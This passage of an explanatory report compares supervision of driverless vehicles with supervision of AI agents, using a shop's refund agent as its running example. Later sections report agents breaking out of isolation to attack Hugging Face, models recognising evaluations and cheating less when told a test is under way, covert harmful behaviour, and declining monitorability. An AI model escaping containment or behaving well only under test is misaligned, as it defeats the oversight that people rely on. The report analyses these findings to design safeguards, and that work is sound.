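None of these measures catches an error that loses money slowly. If two of the agent's twelve refunds an hour are unjustified and average $40, the shop loses $960 a day without the agent reaching any limit. If staff checked 20 random refunds a day, they would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one unjustified refund on the first day, although they would still have to recognise it. The formula also leaves out other harm, such as unfairly rejected claims or leaked customer data.

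### How much freedom do people give agents?

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, mostly from its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

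The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32% of interruptions, was to correct it or give it missing technical information. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more corrections anyway.

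The same study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About half were in software engineering. 80% of the actions appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest (87%), probably because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

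People who approve an agent's actions may not check them carefully. According to Anthropic's August report on auto mode, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

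The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check beats human review. But this probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default in most Claude Code plans, so the February figures probably understate how independently its agents now work.

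Evidence outside coding is more limited. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) examined 28 records of language models in computer network operations. Only 13 were working systems, and none showed broad closed-loop control, in which the system finds a problem, chooses a fix and applies it without a person.

### When is human approval worth the cost?

If employees had to approve all 144 refunds a day, many would probably start approving them without checking. Hsu and colleagues would then move the agent from T2 to T3, because its real autonomy depends on what reviewers do, not on what the settings require. They suggest testing whether reviewers notice errors by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and intercepting it before it takes effect.

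The shop can estimate how large a refund must be for employee approval to save money. If an employee costs $25 an hour and takes a minute per refund, each check costs about 42 cents. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong. If the employee catches every error, a check saves an average of 1% of the refund, so checking saves money on refunds above about $42. If the employee catches only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, checking saves money only on refunds above about $306.

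It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for approval rarely and for larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Users must have rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but they were clearly reading them.

### Widening the domain on evidence

California approves driverless vehicles in stages, and the shop can do the same with its agent. At first, the agent only proposes refunds, and staff decide whether to approve them. It may then issue refunds of up to $50 without staff approval, and later up to $200.

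The rule of three showed that 440,000 miles are little evidence about fatal truck crashes, but for refunds it gives useful results within weeks. After 300 carefully checked refunds without an error, about two days' worth at 144 a day, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. After 3,000, or about three weeks' worth, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The shop can also tolerate some mistakes and learn from them, because a wrong $40 refund injures nobody.

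The evidence applies only to similar cases. Three weeks of refunds under $50 provide little evidence about $200 claims, which are more attractive to fraudsters. Staff should therefore check a separate sample of larger claims before raising the limit. Fraudsters may also change their methods once they learn how the agent decides.

Permissions should narrow again when the evidence for them no longer applies. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a company's claim about an agent can lapse if the company changes the model, adds a more dangerous type of action or removes an important control. The shop could test a new model on customers' old claims without paying anything, then resume payments at the $50 limit.

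Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between claims a company only asserts, claims it has tested, and claims an independent assessor has tested. The shop's own tests are probably enough for an agent that issues small refunds, but an independent assessor should test one that releases bank transfers.

### Do narrow domains make general agents useless?

People value general agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. An agent confined to refunds can't arrange a replacement delivery or work out that forty complaints about broken lamps point to one faulty batch. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an overcautious layer could block every action and still count as safe.

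One response is to let an agent read widely but change very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes high autonomy as viable even under strict rules when an agent can't alter any official record. The shop's agent could search all complaints with customers' names removed, trace the faulty batch, and draft a recall notice for a person to send. It would need more data than the refund domain allows, and a leak would do more damage, but the agent couldn't spend any more money than it can now.

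Hsu and colleagues offer another solution for companies whose employees build many agents on a shared platform. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents this way, so nobody can list every task in advance. The platform can instead leave the tasks open-ended and limit the dangerous actions any agent may take, for example by blocking payments unless a person approves them. Testers would also have to check what agents can do together, because one might collect data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, even if none of them could do all three.

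Liu goes further and argues that the right constraints make agents more capable. Even rare errors become likely over a long task. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Checkpoints and limits on repeated attempts can catch errors before they spread. In one benchmark that Liu cites, the same model scored between 48.4% and 56.8% depending on the software around it. But that software also supplies tools and memory, so the result doesn't show that restrictions improved performance.

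Few of an agent's actions are irreversible, but strict limits on those few could still remove much of the value of its work. A coding agent may edit and test files a thousand times in order to release one new version to customers.

Narrow domains therefore have a drawback, which is smaller when more of the work falls inside them. If nine out of ten refund claims are routine and under $200, the shop loses little by sending the rest to staff. A narrow domain suits an executive's general assistant much less well, because its tasks change daily and each new type would need its own limits and tests. A ceiling on that assistant's actions is more practical than a list of tasks.

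## Where does the comparison between vehicles and AI agents fail?

The comparison with vehicles works well for a refund agent, which does one job with four tools. It works less well for an agent that writes software or searches the internet for days. Some differences between vehicles and agents only call for extra precautions, but others weaken the main lessons from transport, including the idea that good test results justify removing the human.

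### Agents can look for a way out

A train can't look for a way off its track, and a crane will find a gap in the fence around a container yard only by accident. An AI agent tries different ways to finish its task, including some its designers may not have foreseen. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

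The lesson about segregation is weaker for AI agents, because small gaps matter more when an agent is searching for them. Suppose there are 50 possible ways around a restriction, each with an independent 1% chance of being open. A machine that comes across one of them at random has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all 50 has about a 40% chance of finding at least one open.

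The best remedy is to limit what an agent can do if it gets out. This is a strong remedy for the refund agent, whose credential and payment limits work outside the model. It is much weaker for a coding agent, which may need to download software, run new programs and use its company's passwords, because each extra permission gives the agent more ways to act.

Companies should also test the isolation before each run. A metro train can't leave until its doors have locked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that had no comparable safeguard and ran even though a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A simple check would try to reach an outside address and block the agent from starting if it succeeded. This would detect missing isolation, but not a subtle gap in it.

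### Nobody can map an agent's tasks

Engineers can measure a railway line and its surroundings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how to describe the conditions an automatic train will meet, including track, signals, weather and road crossings. The model includes how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. Testers can then choose test cases in the proportions the train will encounter.

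An AI system's error rate depends on the mix of cases. Wiesbrock gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. With Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

Nobody has a comparable description of the texts and tasks a general agent will encounter. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the ways such agents can fail are open-ended, so tests alone can't provide enough assurance for safety-critical work. People also change what they ask for once they have an agent, whereas a truck's ability to drive in rain doesn't affect how often it rains.

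Even the refund agent has this problem. Suppose it gets 1% of ordinary claims and 20% of disputed claims wrong. If 5% of claims are disputed, its overall error rate is about 2%. If fraudsters push that share up to 20%, the error rate rises to 4.8%, although the agent hasn't changed. A record of 3,000 clean refunds is therefore reassuring only while the mix of claims stays about the same.

One remedy is to test agents on realistic samples of their future work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, uses simulated deployment to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's predictions were more accurate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than tests with deliberately challenging prompts in all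 4 comparisons.

These results are promising, but the sample is small. A method no better than the previous model's record would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons by chance about 11% of the time. The approach also suits a shop with thousands of old claims better than a company whose agent does something new, because the company has no past work to sample.

### Stopping halfway

A truck that has stopped on the shoulder usually does no further harm, and neither does a refund agent that has stopped issuing refunds. With other tasks, stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new provider. If it cancels Friday's payments with the old provider and a safety check then stops it before it has set up the new ones, the company's 200 employees don't get paid.

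This agent is more like an airliner than a truck, because it has to reach a safe place before it stops. The minimal risk condition is still a useful idea, but a stop button alone doesn't provide one. Someone has to work out, for each step, what would happen if the agent stopped there.

Changing the order of the steps often solves this. The agent could set up the new payments on hold, and cancel the old ones only when a person has checked the new ones and is ready to release them. That way, it could stop at almost any point without anyone missing a salary. Metro controllers do something similar when they try to bring a faulty train to the next platform instead of leaving it in a tunnel.

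Databases offer an even better remedy, the *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the program stops partway through, the database restores the earlier state. Programmers have relied on this for decades, and it works very well inside one company's database. It rarely works across companies, since an airline won't undo a booking just because the hotel's system has failed.

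When a task spans several companies, the agent needs to plan how to reverse each step, for example by booking only refundable tickets. Steps that can't be reversed, such as emailing every customer, should come last, after a person has approved them. This makes stopping much safer, but a task with many irreversible steps will still have points with no good way to stop.

A person can also take over from an agent, but may need a long time to find out what it has done. A driver who reaches a stopped truck can see where it is, but someone who takes over a task after 300 steps has to reconstruct those steps from the log while suppliers or customers wait.

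Companies may therefore want two ways to stop an agent, much as a train has ordinary and emergency brakes. The ordinary one would let the agent continue to the next safe point. The emergency one would cancel its credential immediately. This could leave work half done, but it is the right choice if the agent is causing harm.

### Do tests count if the model suspects a test?

A truck's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a highway, but AI models can recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to. Some vehicle software has recognised tests too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them, but its engineers had written that software on purpose.

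The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model concluded it was being tested or changed its behavior.

Several properties that help people monitor AI models are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind its findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

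There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about work at the testing company Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when a model's awareness of the test was removed and decreased when awareness was added.

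By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

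A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in use, so the test can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Nobody knows how much to correct for this, and developers could help by publishing more. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little about whether those choices became better or worse.

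Awareness of being tested doesn't rise with every new model. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found it in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test, so the newer model may just have mentioned this less often.

This problem weakens one of the most useful lessons from transport, which is to give a machine more freedom after it has done well in tests. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the model may have behaved well only for the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that a model often gave invalid reasons for believing that real people were part of a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought that nothing was real.

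More realistic tests are part of the remedy. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often as they did in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The other part is to collect more evidence after release, as European regulators did when they added emissions tests on public roads. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

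Checking real results is a strong remedy for the refund agent because staff can see whether a refund was justified, whatever the model inferred when it paid. But this offers little protection against rare and severe harm, because the first failure in real use could be the disaster that the tests were meant to prevent.

### A thousand copies with the same fault

A weakness in an AI model is present in every copy, whereas one truck driver's tiredness doesn't make other drivers tired. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same refund agent, and each has a 1% chance per day of losing $20,000, the maximum loss calculated earlier. If the failures are independent, about ten shops lose a total of $200,000 on a typical day, and the number of shops exceeds 18 on fewer than one day in 100.

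If a shared fault causes all the failures, the average loss is the same, but nothing happens on 99 days out of 100 and all the shops together lose $20 million on the other day. An insurer could make a profit for a year and then be bankrupted by a single day's losses.

Driverless trucks share software, as copies of an AI agent do, so the difference between them is partly one of scale. Truck fleets are still small, and each truck meets different traffic, but a message that tricks one copy of a popular agent can reach thousands of others within minutes.

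Shared weaknesses also make layers of safeguards less reliable. Anthropic's automatic check missed 11% of dangerous commands in a test. A second, equally good check would cut this to about 1.2% if its misses were independent of the first's, but 11% would still get through if it missed the same commands.

Using another company's model for the second check should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers, although the problems were most prominent in the one they mainly studied. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to extend their safety guarantees to several agents working together.

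Fixed rules are a better second layer, because a $200 limit doesn't depend on any model's judgement. A payment company could also set a total limit for all the shops that use the same agent. To guard against bad updates, the developer can send each new version to ten shops for a week before the other 990 get it. That would probably catch faults that show up in ordinary use, but it wouldn't stop a new trick that works on the version every shop already has. For that, the shops would need a shared alarm that lets the first shop to discover the trick pause the agent at all the others.

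### Who sets the rules for agents?

A mine owner can set the rules for everyone on the site, and a shop has similar control over its own order system, so the comparison holds well for agents that work inside one company. It is weaker for agents that book travel or buy supplies, because they work on other companies' systems. Those companies haven't agreed to the agent's limits and may not know they are dealing with an agent.

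Regulators also have less control over agents than over trains. Rio Tinto needed approval before it could run trains without a crew, but most AI agents can start work without a regulator's approval, with exceptions in fields such as banking and medicine, where existing rules may apply. Government tests can also depend on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released a model without AISI's testing for the first time.

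Transport investigators such as Australia's ATSB can demand records after an accident, and other companies can learn from their reports. METR wants AI companies to log incidents involving agents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would be a useful start, but while it is voluntary, a company can refuse access in the cases where outsiders most need it.

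Liability is also unsettled, even though the European Union's new rules make clear that software is a product. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is undecided, so the allegation doesn't show what the law requires.

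Foreseeability is especially hard to judge for agents. Any trucking company can foresee a crash, but a developer may say that it could not have predicted the particular method an agent found. A court could reply that the developer should have expected the agent to find some method, even if nobody could have said which one. A settlement would leave that question open. Even a clear win for California might not determine who pays when a shop's agent, running on another company's model, harms a customer.

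Until the law is clearer, companies can use contracts to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes. This works reasonably well between a shop and its software supplier, but a contract can't bind a stranger whom the agent harms. Legislatures could copy Britain's rule for automated vehicles and require an insurer to pay first. That would be a strong remedy for people who can identify the company behind the agent, but an agent that sends a fraudulent invoice may leave no equivalent of a truck's number plate to show whose it was.
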